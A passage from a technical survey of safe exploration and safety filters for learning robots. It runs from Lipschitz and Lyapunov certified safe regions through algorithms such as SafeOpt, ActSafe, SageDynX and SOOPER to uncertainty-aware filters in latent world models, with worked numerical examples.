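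The same reasoning covers positions up to 4. From 4.2, the robot could land as far out as 3.6, which is beyond the firm ground but within the current region, so 4.2 is safe too. On the grid that Bıyık and colleagues use, with a point every 0.2, the region grows to 4.4. It stops there because from 4.6 the robot might land at 4.8, outside the region. The true limit is 8.8, and the robot would need more data to get closer to it.

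Elimination and outward growth can produce different safe regions. A robot stuck in harmless mud breaks no constraint and never will, so elimination would keep the mud in the safe region. Bıyık and colleagues exclude it because the robot can't return. Their stricter rule makes sense for a robot that is meant to keep learning. In their simulation, a robot that jumped at random soon ended up in the mud.

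The guarantee is certain, not just probable, if the Lipschitz constants are not too small and nothing is random. But the method has to examine the states one by one, which is practical only when a few variables describe each state.

### Lyapunov functions

A continuous world has infinitely many states, so an agent can't check each one separately. Control engineers often look for a function that lets them certify a whole region at once. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Lyapunov function, v(x), which is zero at a goal state and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. For a mechanical system, energy is often a good candidate for v. The states with v(x) ≤ c form a level set. If a policy lowers v at every step from every state in this set except the goal, a system that starts in the set stays there and gradually approaches the goal.

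Hsu and colleagues point out that such a region is safe only if it contains no state that breaks a constraint. For example, a policy that always returns a drone to its landing pad would be unsafe if there were a tree in the region. Berkenkamp and colleagues count only leaving the region as a failure, so their method doesn't check for obstacles separately.

Since the agent doesn't know the true dynamics, it has to show that v decreases under all the dynamics it considers possible. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which predicts a next state μ with an error of at most βσ. If v changes by at most Lᵥ per unit of distance, its value at the true next state is at most

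v(μ) + Lᵥβσ

The policy passes at state x if this upper limit is below v(x).

The agent can test only a finite grid of states, so it needs a second margin to cover the states in between. If every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, the upper limit must be below v(x) − Lτ. Here L is a combined constant,

L = Lᵥ × L_f × (L_π + 1) + Lᵥ

where L_f and L_π limit how fast the dynamics and the policy can change. A policy that reacts very differently in neighbouring states has a large L_π, and therefore needs a finer grid.

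Suppose a system has one variable x between −1 and 1, and v(x) = x², so Lᵥ is 2. If L_f and L_π are both 1, L is 6. At x = 0.8, v is 0.64. The model predicts that the next state will be 0.5, where v is 0.25.

| Error limit βσ | Grid distance τ | Upper limit on the next v | Must be below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.58 | Pass |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.34 | Fail |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.58 | Fail |

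A finer grid would solve the problem in the second row, though it would require more computation. Only a more certain model would help in the third row, because 0.65 is above even the current value of 0.64.

Every grid state in the level set has to pass. If one state with v = 0.3 fails, c must be below 0.3, however accurate the model is further out. Very close to the goal, v is smaller than the margin Lτ, so no state there can pass, whatever the model predicts. The method therefore needs a small starting region where the designer already has a working policy.

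Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that the agent had to keep upright. The motor was too weak to stop the pendulum from falling once it leaned beyond a certain angle. The agent started with a simplified model that assumed too low a mass and no friction. A policy based on that model used too little force and kept the pendulum up only from a small range of states. The agent used the Gaussian process to learn the model's errors and trained a small neural network as its new policy. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still lay inside the true one, which the researchers could compute from the simulation. The pendulum never fell during learning.

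The experiment doesn't test the full guarantee. The values of β that the theory calls for made learning slow, so Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2. With that value, v is highly likely to decrease at any given state, but not at every state at once. The pendulum also has only two variables, its angle and its speed, so a fine grid over its states is manageable.

### Safety filters

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use the incident to introduce the safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it fails the check. The filter works the same way whether the action comes from a person, a conventional controller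 or a half-trained neural network.

Hsu and colleagues divide a filter into three parts. A fallback is a policy that can keep the system safe, such as braking. A monitor checks whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action. An intervention rule specifies what to do if the fallback would not work, and the simplest rule is to switch to the fallback instead of taking the proposed action.

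If a filter accepts an action only after checking that the fallback will still work afterwards, the system provably stays safe forever, provided the fallback works at the start. When the next proposed action fails the check, the filter can use the fallback, which it has already found to work from that state. The fallback must remain available even if the filter never uses it.

When the safe region is known, the filter only has to check whether the proposed action would leave it. If the agent at position 2 of the cart's track proposes to go forward, position 3 is outside the region, so the filter reverses the cart instead. When the safe region isn't known, the filter can simulate the proposed action followed by the fallback. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can change its action every tenth of a second. Braking, the fallback, slows it by between 6 and 8 metres per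 second squared, depending on the road, so it needs between 25 and 33.3 metres to stop. Another tenth of a second at full speed takes it 2 metres closer. The filter therefore lets the car carry on only while it is at least 35.3 metres from the wall, so that it can stop in time even though its exact stopping point can't be predicted.

If the car learned that its brakes always achieve a deceleration of 8 m/s², the filter could wait until the car was 27 metres from the wall before intervening. The more accurate model would let the car drive 8.3 metres further without intervention, but the wall would be just as dangerous.

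According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), a safety filter can use any fallback, provided that its monitor accurately predicts whether the fallback will succeed. A weak fallback fails this check more often, so the filter interferes more. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by the set of states in which each leaves the proposed action unchanged. The ideal filter intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest safe region. However, Hsu and colleagues report that the standard method of computing that region is practical for no more than about six continuous variables.

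Switching to the fallback at the last moment can make a robot jerk back and forth at the boundary. Wang and colleagues describe a smoother alternative, the control barrier function, which measures how much safety margin is left and limits how fast it can shrink. For example, if each action must preserve at least 90% of the margin, a margin of 10 can fall no lower than 9 after one action and 8.1 after two. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one, so its corrections start small and increase as the robot nears the boundary.

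A filter also needs a safe action to take in place of an unsafe one. *Physical AI* (2026) lists the practical requirements as fresh estimates of the current state, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback in case the filter's own calculation fails. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) criticizes most safeguards for language models because they detect an unsafe action without specifying what the system should do instead. Refusing to continue is a fallback only if stopping is safe, and an aircraft in a dive can't simply stop.

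A safety filter's monitor checks actions with a world model, so the filter, like any other user of the model, can accept an unsafe action as safe. Suppose the model always predicts that a car's brakes will achieve 8 metres per second squared, but the road is wet and they achieve only 6. The filter lets the car drive towards a wall at 20 metres per second until it is 25 metres away, the predicted stopping distance, and then brakes as hard as it can. The car hits the wall at 10 metres per second.

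## Extending the safe region as data accumulates

The safe region that an agent can certify depends on its data as well as on where the hazards are. The jumping robot of Bıyık and colleagues could certify positions only up to 4.4, although it would have been safe as far as 8.8. Since the robot can act inside its region without risk, it can close part of this gap by repeating four steps:

1. Act inside the current safe region and record the results.
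2. Use the new data to shrink the error estimates.
3. Recompute the safe region, which can grow because fewer bad outcomes are now possible.
4. Continue from the larger region.

The loop stays safe only if the error estimates are valid, and it can extend the region only if data from inside also reduce the uncertainty just outside.

### Growing from a single safe point

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an early algorithm of this kind. SafeOpt searches for the setting with the highest value, for example on a device that stimulates the spinal cord, but it must never try a setting whose value is below a safety threshold. It models the unknown values with a Gaussian process and starts from settings already known to be safe. The paper proves that SafeOpt converges to the best setting it can reach without going below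 the threshold.

A simplified example without the Gaussian process shows how the region grows. Suppose a setting x has a safety value of 1 − x²/4, which must never fall below 0, so the true limits of the safe region are −2 and 2. The agent knows only that x = 0 is safe and that the safety value changes by at most 2 per unit of x. It can measure the value exactly at any setting it tries.

At x = 0 the agent measures a value of 1. The value can't fall to 0 within a distance of 1/2, so every setting up to 0.5 is safe. The agent then measures at 0.5 and repeats the calculation from there:

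| Setting measured | Safety value | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 0.97 | 0.77 | 1.35 |
| 1.35 | 0.54 | 1.62 |
| 1.62 | 0.34 | 1.79 |

After ten measurements the edge is at 1.993. It approaches 2 but never reaches it, because each step is half the measured value, and that value shrinks towards 0. Near the limit, the true rate of change is about 1, half the maximum the agent assumes, so each measurement closes about half of the remaining gap. If the agent assumed a maximum rate of 4, each measurement would close only about a quarter. If it assumed 0.4, it would certify settings up to 2.5 after the first measurement, and the safety value at 2.5 is −0.56.

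Noise stops the region short of the true limit. Suppose the agent can narrow each safety value to an interval of width ε. It has to plan for the lower end, which may be as much as ε below the true value, so the region stops growing where the true value equals ε, at

x = 2√(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.1, the edge moves to 0.45, 0.87, 1.23 and then 1.49, and approaches 1.90. With ε = 0.4, it gets no further than 1.55.

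The agent can reduce ε by repeating measurements, but the number it needs rises quickly as ε shrinks. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent needs 16 measurements of one setting to get a 95% interval narrower than 0.1, and 1,537 to get one narrower than 0.01. The additional measurements move the limit from 1.90 to 1.99. A Gaussian process needs fewer measurements at each setting because it also uses measurements from nearby settings.

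### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can switch from any setting to any other, but a robot has to travel between states and might get stuck on the way. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended the method to this case. Their agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. It adds a state to its region only if the state passes three tests:

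- The lowest plausible safety value of some state already in the region, minus an allowance for the distance between the two, is at or above the threshold.
- The agent can reach the new state in one step from the region.
- The agent can get back to the region through states that it has already classed as safe.

A crater with a flat floor might pass the first two tests, but a rover that can't climb out again would fail the third.

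The agent must also decide where to measure. Turchetta and colleagues call a state an expander if the highest plausible measurement there would certify at least one new state as safe. In the worked example, the agent knows after the first measurement that the safety value at 0.5 is between 0 and 2. A value of 2 would certify every state up to 1.5, so 0.5 is an expander. The starting point isn't an expander because the agent already knows the value there. The algorithm picks the expander with the widest interval, travels to it by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and recomputes the safe region. It stops when no expander has an interval wider than ε.

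This is optimism, as in R-max, but the agent uses it only to choose among states that have already passed a pessimistic test.

With high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually certifies every state that any algorithm could certify with measurements of accuracy ε. Turchetta and colleagues define this limit by repeatedly applying the three tests to the true safety values, reduced by ε, until no more states pass. They demonstrated the algorithm on digital terrain models, with a rover exploring an unknown map.

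### When a region can grow

Yang and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the agent knows the constraints but not which states its actions lead to. As before, the model gives a set of possible next states for each state-action pair.

They prove that a safe region can grow under a given model if and only if there is a group of state-action pairs outside it whose states all meet the constraints and whose possible next states under the model all lie in the region or the group itself. Adding such a group to the region gives a larger safe region. Conversely, if the region is smaller than the largest safe region, the pairs it is missing form such a group.

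The pairs may have to join the safe region at the same time. If two positions lead only to each other, neither can join alone, because its next state would be outside the region, but both can join at once.

Once an agent has found the largest safe region under its current model, a model update can therefore enlarge that region only if it rules out some next state for a pair outside the region. Otherwise, the same group of pairs could have joined before the update.

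The agent collects all its data inside the safe region. To extend the region, it must use those data to reduce its uncertainty about state-action pairs it has never tried, which is possible only if it assumes some connection between the tried and untried pairs. Yang and colleagues conclude that safe exploration needs a continuity assumption, and they use Lipschitz continuity. But the corollary requires only some connection, so the weighted sum of features that the KWIK learner relied on in the navigation problem would also work.

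Even a correct Lipschitz constant may be too large to let the safe region grow. The cart in the previous section had a safe region of positions 1 and 2, and under its model, reversing at position 3 could lead to either 2 or 4. The agent can't safely try this, but it can observe that reversing at position 2 leads to 1. If the outcome changed by at most 1 from one position to the next, reversing at 3 could lead no further than 2, and position 3 would join the region. But the slope at position 4 is so steep that reversing there leads to 5. If reversing at 3 leads to 2, the outcome changes by 3 between positions 3 and 4, and if it leads to 4, the outcome changes by 3 between positions 2 and 3. The correct Lipschitz constant is therefore 3, which permits both outcomes, so the region can't grow.

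### Alternating between the region and the model

A more accurate model gives a larger safe region, and a larger region gives data for a more accurate model. Yang and colleagues call their algorithm safe equilibrium exploration because it alternates between the two until neither changes:

1. Find the largest safe region under the current model.
2. Try every state-action pair in that region, and replace its set of possible next states with the one observed. (The world in this setting is deterministic.)
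3. Outside the region, remove every next state that would be impossible in a world that fits the model and has the assumed Lipschitz constant.
4. Return to step 1.

The model's uncertainty never increases, because the algorithm only removes possible next states. The safe region never shrinks, because a region that was safe under the old model is still safe when fewer outcomes are possible. With finitely many states and actions, the process must end after a finite number of rounds.

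The third step is the hardest to compute. Yang and colleagues represent each possible transition (a state, an action and a next state) as a point in a graph, and draw a line between two points if the Lipschitz assumption allows both transitions in the same world. A possible world is then a group of N points, one for each state-action pair, with lines between all of them. The agent should keep a transition only if it belongs to at least one such group. Checking this is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

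The algorithm therefore uses a simpler test, which removes a transition if all the possible next states of some other state-action pair are incompatible with it. This never removes a transition that the exact test would keep, so it doesn't make exploration less safe, but it may keep some that the exact test would remove. For example, a transition could be compatible with one outcome of a second pair and one outcome of a third, when those two outcomes are incompatible with each other.

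Even the simpler test is slow. In the worst case, the number of operations grows with (NM)³, where N is the number of state-action pairs and M is the largest number of next states allowed for any pair. One of the test problems has 6,355 pairs, most of which begin with up to 13 next states, so (NM)³ is about 560 trillion.

### How far the region grew in experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated systems: an object pushed along a line, a pendulum, and a unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle. They report no constraint violations. Each system has a largest safe region under its true dynamics, and the table shows how much of that region the algorithm found, measured in state-action pairs.

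| System | Conditions | Rounds | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed object | Standard, Lipschitz constant 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| Pushed object | Lipschitz constant 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Pushed object | Lipschitz constant 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| Pushed object | Exact dynamics known only at the resting point | 1 | 0.04% |
| Pendulum | Standard, Lipschitz constant 3 | 14 | 52% |
| Pendulum | Lipschitz constant 4 | 1 | 8.6% |
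| Pendulum | Exact dynamics known in a larger area | 7 | 63% |
| Unicycle | Standard | 10 | 96% |

The true constant for the pushed object is 1.73. An estimate 10% too high only slowed the process, but one 16% too high stopped it almost immediately. Some of the abruptness may come from the coarse grid of whole-number positions and speeds. Still, an agent that chooses a high constant for safety may be unable to explore at all. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high estimate and lowering it until the region grows, but never below the true value. An agent that doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop lowering the estimate, and the region's growth isn't evidence that the estimate is still high enough.

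Initial knowledge mattered as much. For the pushed object, the model had to be exact from the start in a small area around the resting point. Otherwise, the first safe region was too small to provide useful data.

The experimental conditions were also favourable in some respects. Each initial set of next states was centred on the true one, and the agent could start from any state. Because there were at most three variables on a coarse grid, the agent could also try every pair in its region, which most robots could not do.

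### Where growth stops

The process can end while the model is still uncertain. When the region for the pushed object was complete, the model still allowed an average of 5.6 false next states per pair outside it. This did no harm because those pairs were unsafe anyway. In the pendulum experiment, however, the algorithm missed almost half of the safe pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest that the data from inside the region may not have been enough to certify the rest, or that the simpler test may have kept transitions that the exact test would have removed.

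A hazard can also cut off a safe area completely. Suppose that the safety value in the worked example rose above 0 again beyond x = 3. As the agent nears x = 2, its measurements approach 0, so it can certify less and less of what lies beyond, and it can't cross the gap to measure the other side. Even with better measurements, it would need a second safe starting point beyond the hazard, or some other information about that area.

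Safe behaviours can be cut off from each other in the same way, even when they begin in the same place. A robot that stands still beside a ditch is safe, and so is one that takes a fast run-up and jumps across. If every slower run-up ends in the ditch, the robot can't safely work up to the jump by gradually increasing its speed. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, therefore limit their guarantee to policies an agent could reach from its certified ones through a continuous series of safe policies. They regard this as the most any algorithm can guarantee.

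### Methods for larger problems

Three recent algorithms check whole policies or plans against all the dynamics that are plausible under their model, without listing the safe states. Their theorems all rely on Gaussian process error bounds, which assume a known kernel and a known limit on the norm.

#### ActSafe

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) begins with a set of policies already known to be safe. At first, the agent ignores the task and chooses safe policies likely to pass through states where the model is most uncertain. The set of policies known to be safe grows as the uncertainty falls. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to maximizing its reward.

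To be safe, a policy must keep the expected total cost of an episode within a budget. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1, the agent may have at most one collision every ten episodes on average. With high probability, every policy the agent uses meets this condition, and the final policy is close to the best one the expansion can reach. But the number of episodes the theorem requires rises with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

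ActSafe broke no constraints in ten episodes of exploration with Gaussian-process models of a pendulum and of a cart balancing a pole. A version that planned with the average prediction, without allowing for the worst case, broke them. ActSafe's caution reduced its final reward.

For tasks with camera images, ActSafe used a group of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, so the theorem no longer applies. The agent also collected data for 200,000 steps before it was required to be safe, because a network with random initial weights can't predict which actions are dangerous. After that, ActSafe broke the constraints much less than the methods it was compared with, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA.

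#### SageDynX

ActSafe needs someone to reset the robot after each episode. Prajapat and colleagues remove this requirement in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*. Their agent learns during a single continuous run and must stay within its safety limits at every step. It starts in a region where it can stay safely and move from any state to any other. Each plan must keep within the limits and end in this region under all plausible dynamics.

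The agent also has to find useful data, which is difficult when it can't predict exactly where it will go. It looks for a safe plan that would pass through a very uncertain state under at least one plausible model. If the real trajectory stays close to the planned one, the agent collects data near that state. If it strays further than noise alone could cause, the model must have been uncertain somewhere along the way, and the agent has collected data there instead.

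Noise limits how much it can learn. To be sure of finding a point with uncertainty above ε_c, the agent has to plan for one with uncertainty of at least

ε_d = ε_c + L_w × S × (ε_c + η)

where η is the largest possible noise and L_w limits how fast the uncertainty changes between states. S is the sum 1 + (L + L_w) + (L + L_w)² + …, with one term for each step of the plan, and L limits how fast the outcomes change. Suppose L is 1, L_w is 0.1 and η is 0.02. However small ε_c is, ε_d must be at least 0.032 for a plan of ten steps. For 50 steps, it must be at least 2.3. A long plan can therefore make the guarantee useless even when the noise is small.

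SageDynX, the algorithm for carrying out a task, uses this method to explore only until it can find a nearly optimal policy. Prajapat and colleagues prove that it stays safe throughout with high probability and finishes in finite time. They measure optimality over a limited number of steps, and their proof requires the agent to know the dynamics accurately inside its starting region.

#### SOOPER

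*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts with a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, and uses it as a fallback. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the fallback. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

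Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already used 6. If the pessimistic estimate is 5, the total is 11 and the agent has to use the fallback. If more data reduce the estimate to 3, the total is 9 and the agent can take the action. The set of permitted actions grows this way without the agent having to calculate the set's boundary.

SOOPER trains its policy inside the world model and ends a rollout wherever the fallback would take over. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from that point, whereas MOReL's HALT state gives the lowest possible reward. SOOPER's agent therefore learns to avoid the fallback only when it can safely do better, and a bonus for uncertainty encourages it to collect data that will let it do so.

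The safety guarantee again concerns expected cost and applies to every episode with high probability. Wendl and colleagues also prove that the total reward lost during learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. This second result requires a fallback whose expected cost is no higher than the best policy's from every state, including states the fallback would never have entered itself.

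In five simulated tasks whose real dynamics differed from those used for training, SOOPER stayed within the cost budget throughout and performed at least as well as any other method that did so. SOOPER was then used to train a small real race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car earned about twice the reward of its original policy and stayed within the budget throughout learning. Like ActSafe's camera experiments, these tests used groups of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process.

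The three algorithms make different demands and promises:

| | ActSafe | SageDynX | SOOPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed at the start | A set of safe policies | A region where the agent can stay and move freely | A safe fallback policy |
| Safety condition | Expected cost per episode within a budget | Limits respected at every step | Expected discounted cost within a budget |
| Resets | After every episode | None | After every episode |
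| Guarantee on reward | Nearly optimal after exploration ends | Nearly optimal over a limited number of steps | Average loss per episode approaches zero |
| Safety in experiments | No cost with Gaussian processes, some violations with images | Authors report safe operation in simulation | Measured cost within budget |
| Reward in experiments | Slightly below LAMBDA with images | Far closer to optimal than two simpler methods | About twice the original policy's on a real car |

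The rewards come from different tasks, so they don't show which algorithm is best. The safety conditions also differ. A robot that must never hit a person needs a condition that holds at every step, which a limit on average cost does not provide.

### Exploring only what the task needs

An agent may not have to find the whole boundary. Suppose the agent in the worked example knows that the best setting is x = 1. It can stop after three measurements, which certify every setting up to 1.35 as safe. Getting within 0.01 of the true limit takes ten measurements, and the agent would need all ten if the best setting were 1.99.

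An agent that doesn't know the best setting needs another way to decide when to stop. SageDynX compares the highest return possible under any plausible dynamics with a return that the agent can safely achieve even in the worst case. If the first is 10 and the second is 9.8, further exploration can gain at most 0.2. The agent stops if that possible gain is within its tolerance, even if much of the map is still uncertain.

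Prajapat and colleagues compared SageDynX with an agent that explored first and started on the task later, using a simulated drone with six state variables and a simulated car with four. SageDynX's total distance from the path of an agent that knew the true dynamics was about ten times smaller. That total includes the other agent's first 500 steps with the drone, or 1,000 with the car, when it was not attempting the task. This initial disadvantage would matter less over a long enough run.

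Pursuing only the immediate reward can also fail. The best policy may lie outside the current safe region, and the agent may have to collect data where rewards are low before it can certify that a route there is safe. In experiments by As and colleagues on tasks with rare rewards, ActSafe did much better than an agent that pursued only the task reward. Wendl and colleagues agree that expansion is necessary but object to a separate stage for it, since the agent may perform arbitrarily badly during that stage and learn things the task doesn't require. Their uncertainty bonus lets the agent expand its safe region while it works on the task. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) took a similar approach with an add-on for existing algorithms. The add-on explores the safe region only when it needs to learn whether a decision suggested by the original algorithm is safe.

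SageDynX is not guaranteed to finish sooner than full exploration. In the worst case, it has to learn the dynamics everywhere it can safely go, and its time limit is the same. Prajapat and colleagues also prove a minimum number of samples that any algorithm needs in the worst case. With a squared-exponential kernel and n state variables, this minimum grows with (1/ε²) × (ln 1/ε)^(n/2), where ε is the permitted loss of return. SageDynX's upper limit grows with (1/ε²) × (ln 1/ε)^(2n). For four variables and ε = 0.01, the logarithmic factors are about 21 and 202,000. SageDynX's requirements grow at close to the best possible rate as ε shrinks, but the gap between the bounds leaves room for a much faster method.

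An agent that will have other tasks later can benefit from exploring more than its current task requires. In ActSafe's pendulum experiment, the agent explored for ten episodes without any task reward, then used the resulting model to plan how to swing the pendulum upright. An agent that had explored only for that task might have to explore again when given another.

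## Finding the boundary in world models learned by neural networks

Most of the guarantees in the previous section apply to systems that a few variables can describe, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. A robot that works from a camera receives 49,152 numbers in a single colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, and most of them have no bearing on whether the robot is about to spill something. World models for such robots use neural networks to compress each image into a shorter description, called a latent state, and make their predictions in that form.

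### Predicting in a latent space

Most of the models in this section belong to the same family as DreamerV3. They have three main parts:

- An encoder turns the latest image into a latent state z, taking into account what the model predicted from earlier images.
- A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from z and an action.
- A decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state.

Training adjusts the encoder, dynamics network and decoder together so that the decoder recovers the image and the dynamics network predicts the latent state that the encoder produces from the next image.

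A Lipschitz bound or a Gaussian process needs a distance that reflects how similar two situations are. But a neural world model learns its latent space during training, so distances in that space have no fixed physical meaning. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) points out that a latent state can be close to the predicted one and still describe something physically impossible.

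The encoder may also discard important information, such as the presence of an obstacle. A safe situation and an unsafe one can then have the same latent state, and the model may fail to predict a collision even if it predicts every latent state correctly.

### A safety filter that works from images

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter for hazards that are easy to recognize in a picture but hard to write down as a formula, such as sweets spilling from an open bag. They first train a classifier ℓ(z) on images labelled safe or failed, so that it gives failures a negative score. They then use reinforcement learning inside the world model to estimate a safety value:

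V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)]}

Here E is the average over the next latent states z′ that the model predicts for action a. If the model predicts a single outcome for each action, V is the lowest score the agent will encounter when it acts as safely as it can. For example, if the safest course leads through states that score 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2, V is −0.2 even at the first state, which looks harmless. A negative value means the agent can no longer avoid a failure, like the cart at position 4 of its track. The filter allows an action if the predicted next state has a positive value, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest safety value.

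Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, using a world model trained on 2,000 random drives. The filter's division of states into safe and unsafe closely matched an exact calculation, with an F1 score of 0.984 (1 is perfect). The filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% when added to a robot policy trained by imitation. An F1 score combines needless refusals and missed dangers into one number, but Nakamura and colleagues report that the filter did not impede a competent policy that picked up a bag of sweets.

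Even a perfect solution for V would guarantee safety only with respect to the data used to train the model and the classifier. In the car experiment, Nakamura and colleagues started each imagined trajectory from a real image and stopped it after 25 steps, to keep it from drifting too far from the training data.

### Treating uncertainty as a failure

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on drives that never entered a forbidden rectangle. When the model had to predict a drive into the rectangle, which was outside its training data, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. A safety filter trained on such predictions learns to classify driving into the rectangle as safe.

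The UNISafe method counts a highly uncertain prediction as a failure in its own right. It measures uncertainty using several small networks (five for the robot-arm tasks), each of which predicts the next latent state as a normal distribution. UNISafe calculates the entropy of the pooled predictions, which measures how spread out they are, and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. The difference, called the Jensen–Rényi divergence, measures how much the networks disagree and leaves out the randomness that they all predict.

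For two networks with the same standard deviation σ, whose predictions of a single number differ by Δ, the uncertainty is

u = −ln[(1 + exp(−Δ²/4σ²))/2]

A difference of 0.1 gives an uncertainty of 0.005 if σ is 0.5, 0.12 if σ is 0.1, and 0.69 if σ is 0.02. The same difference therefore gives a higher uncertainty when each network predicts less noise.

UNISafe chooses its uncertainty threshold using conformal prediction on held-out trajectories. For each trajectory, it finds the level of uncertainty that only a small, preset share of the steps exceed. It then sets the threshold high enough to cover most of these levels. This limits how often UNISafe rejects a familiar transition, but not how often it accepts an unfamiliar one, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can also be inaccurate for familiar transitions.

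UNISafe then replaces the classifier's score with

min{ℓ(z), c(u_max − u)}

where u_max is the threshold and c is a positive constant. The score is negative if the classifier detects a failure or the uncertainty exceeds the threshold. The safety value therefore also falls below zero in states from which the agent can't avoid an uncertain prediction, so the fallback takes over before the agent gets there.

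Seo and colleagues tested the threshold on a simulated car whose training data contained no failures. With the calibrated threshold, the filter rejected 7% of safe states and accepted 5% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 changed these figures to 2% and 57%, and lowering it by 0.3 changed them to 15% and 4%. They also judged each predicted latent state by how common such states were in the training data. That test accepted 44% of unsafe states, because the model tends to predict familiar-looking states in unfamiliar situations. Including the action in the test reduced this to 13%.

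In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without letting the top one fall off. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| Nakamura and colleagues | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% | 38% |
| UNISafe, using variance between predictions | 18% | 28% | 54% | 51% |

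A filter trained only on successful runs, which could detect failures only by their unfamiliarity, failed 28% of the time. UNISafe's advantage therefore came from combining examples of known failures with a test for unknown ones. But UNISafe overrode five times as many actions as the filter without that test. The results don't show how many of those actions were safe, though the rise in unfinished trials suggests that some were.

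A real robot had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded attempts that had made the tower collapse, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the earlier filter. Because every replay was of a failure, this test can't measure how often a filter refuses actions needlessly. In a separate demonstration, a person controlled the arm by hand, and UNISafe allowed the careful tilting that the game requires.

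### Uncertainty that falls as the error grows

UNISafe relies on the networks disagreeing wherever the world model is wrong. Berger and colleagues tested whether this holds when a latent model predicts many steps ahead. They trained two versions of Dreamer's latent model on four simulated tasks, in which the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart or make a robot run or hop. They trained each version five times per task, for a million steps each time.

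For each trained model, they selected the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement between five networks and the ten with the highest, and predicted 50 steps ahead from each. Another network estimated the robot's body position from each predicted latent state. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the simulated positions with the estimates.

The error grew over time from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement stayed low throughout for the familiar states. For the unfamiliar ones, it started high but soon fell to the same level, even as the error kept growing.

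Berger and colleagues attribute this to what they call attractor behaviour. A model that predicts joint angles and speeds directly tends to become unstable in states unlike its training data, so its networks disagree more and more. The latent model's predictions instead drifted back towards states common in its training data. Its networks agreed there because they had been trained on many similar transitions, even though the real robot was in a different state.

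Suppose a single number describes the state, the training data lie around 0, and disagreement equals the distance from 0. The real robot starts at 8 and stays there, but the model halves the number at every step, so it predicts 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. After four steps, disagreement has fallen from 8 to 0.5, while the error has risen from 0 to 7.5.

The drift also made the models consistently overestimate the reward when they predicted without new images, probably because the most familiar states were those of a robot performing well. When a new image corrected the latent state at every step, the reward predictions were accurate.

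The attractor is less well supported than the mismatch between disagreement and error. The evidence for it comes from two-dimensional plots of the best training run for each task, and Berger and colleagues describe the attractor as an observation, not a definitive finding. The curves for disagreement and error, by contrast, average 500 predictions at each time step.

Berger and colleagues didn't test a safety filter, but their results suggest which errors UNISafe would miss. UNISafe's safety value depends on the worst step of a trajectory, so high disagreement at the start still counts after the prediction has drifted back to familiar states. A rule that averages disagreement over the whole trajectory would be more likely to miss this early disagreement. But neither rule would detect the errors that grew from familiar starting states, because disagreement was low at every step. Berger and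 colleagues suspect that these errors come from the way the models represent the world, and that a better measure of uncertainty can't fix them alone.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

A robot can also check its model while it acts. Cao and Bansal, whose slippery-zone experiment showed an ensemble agreeing on the wrong speed, base their filter on errors that the robot observes. The model predicts the next latent state before the robot acts, and the encoder then produces a latent state from the new image. The latest error is the distance between these two latent states.

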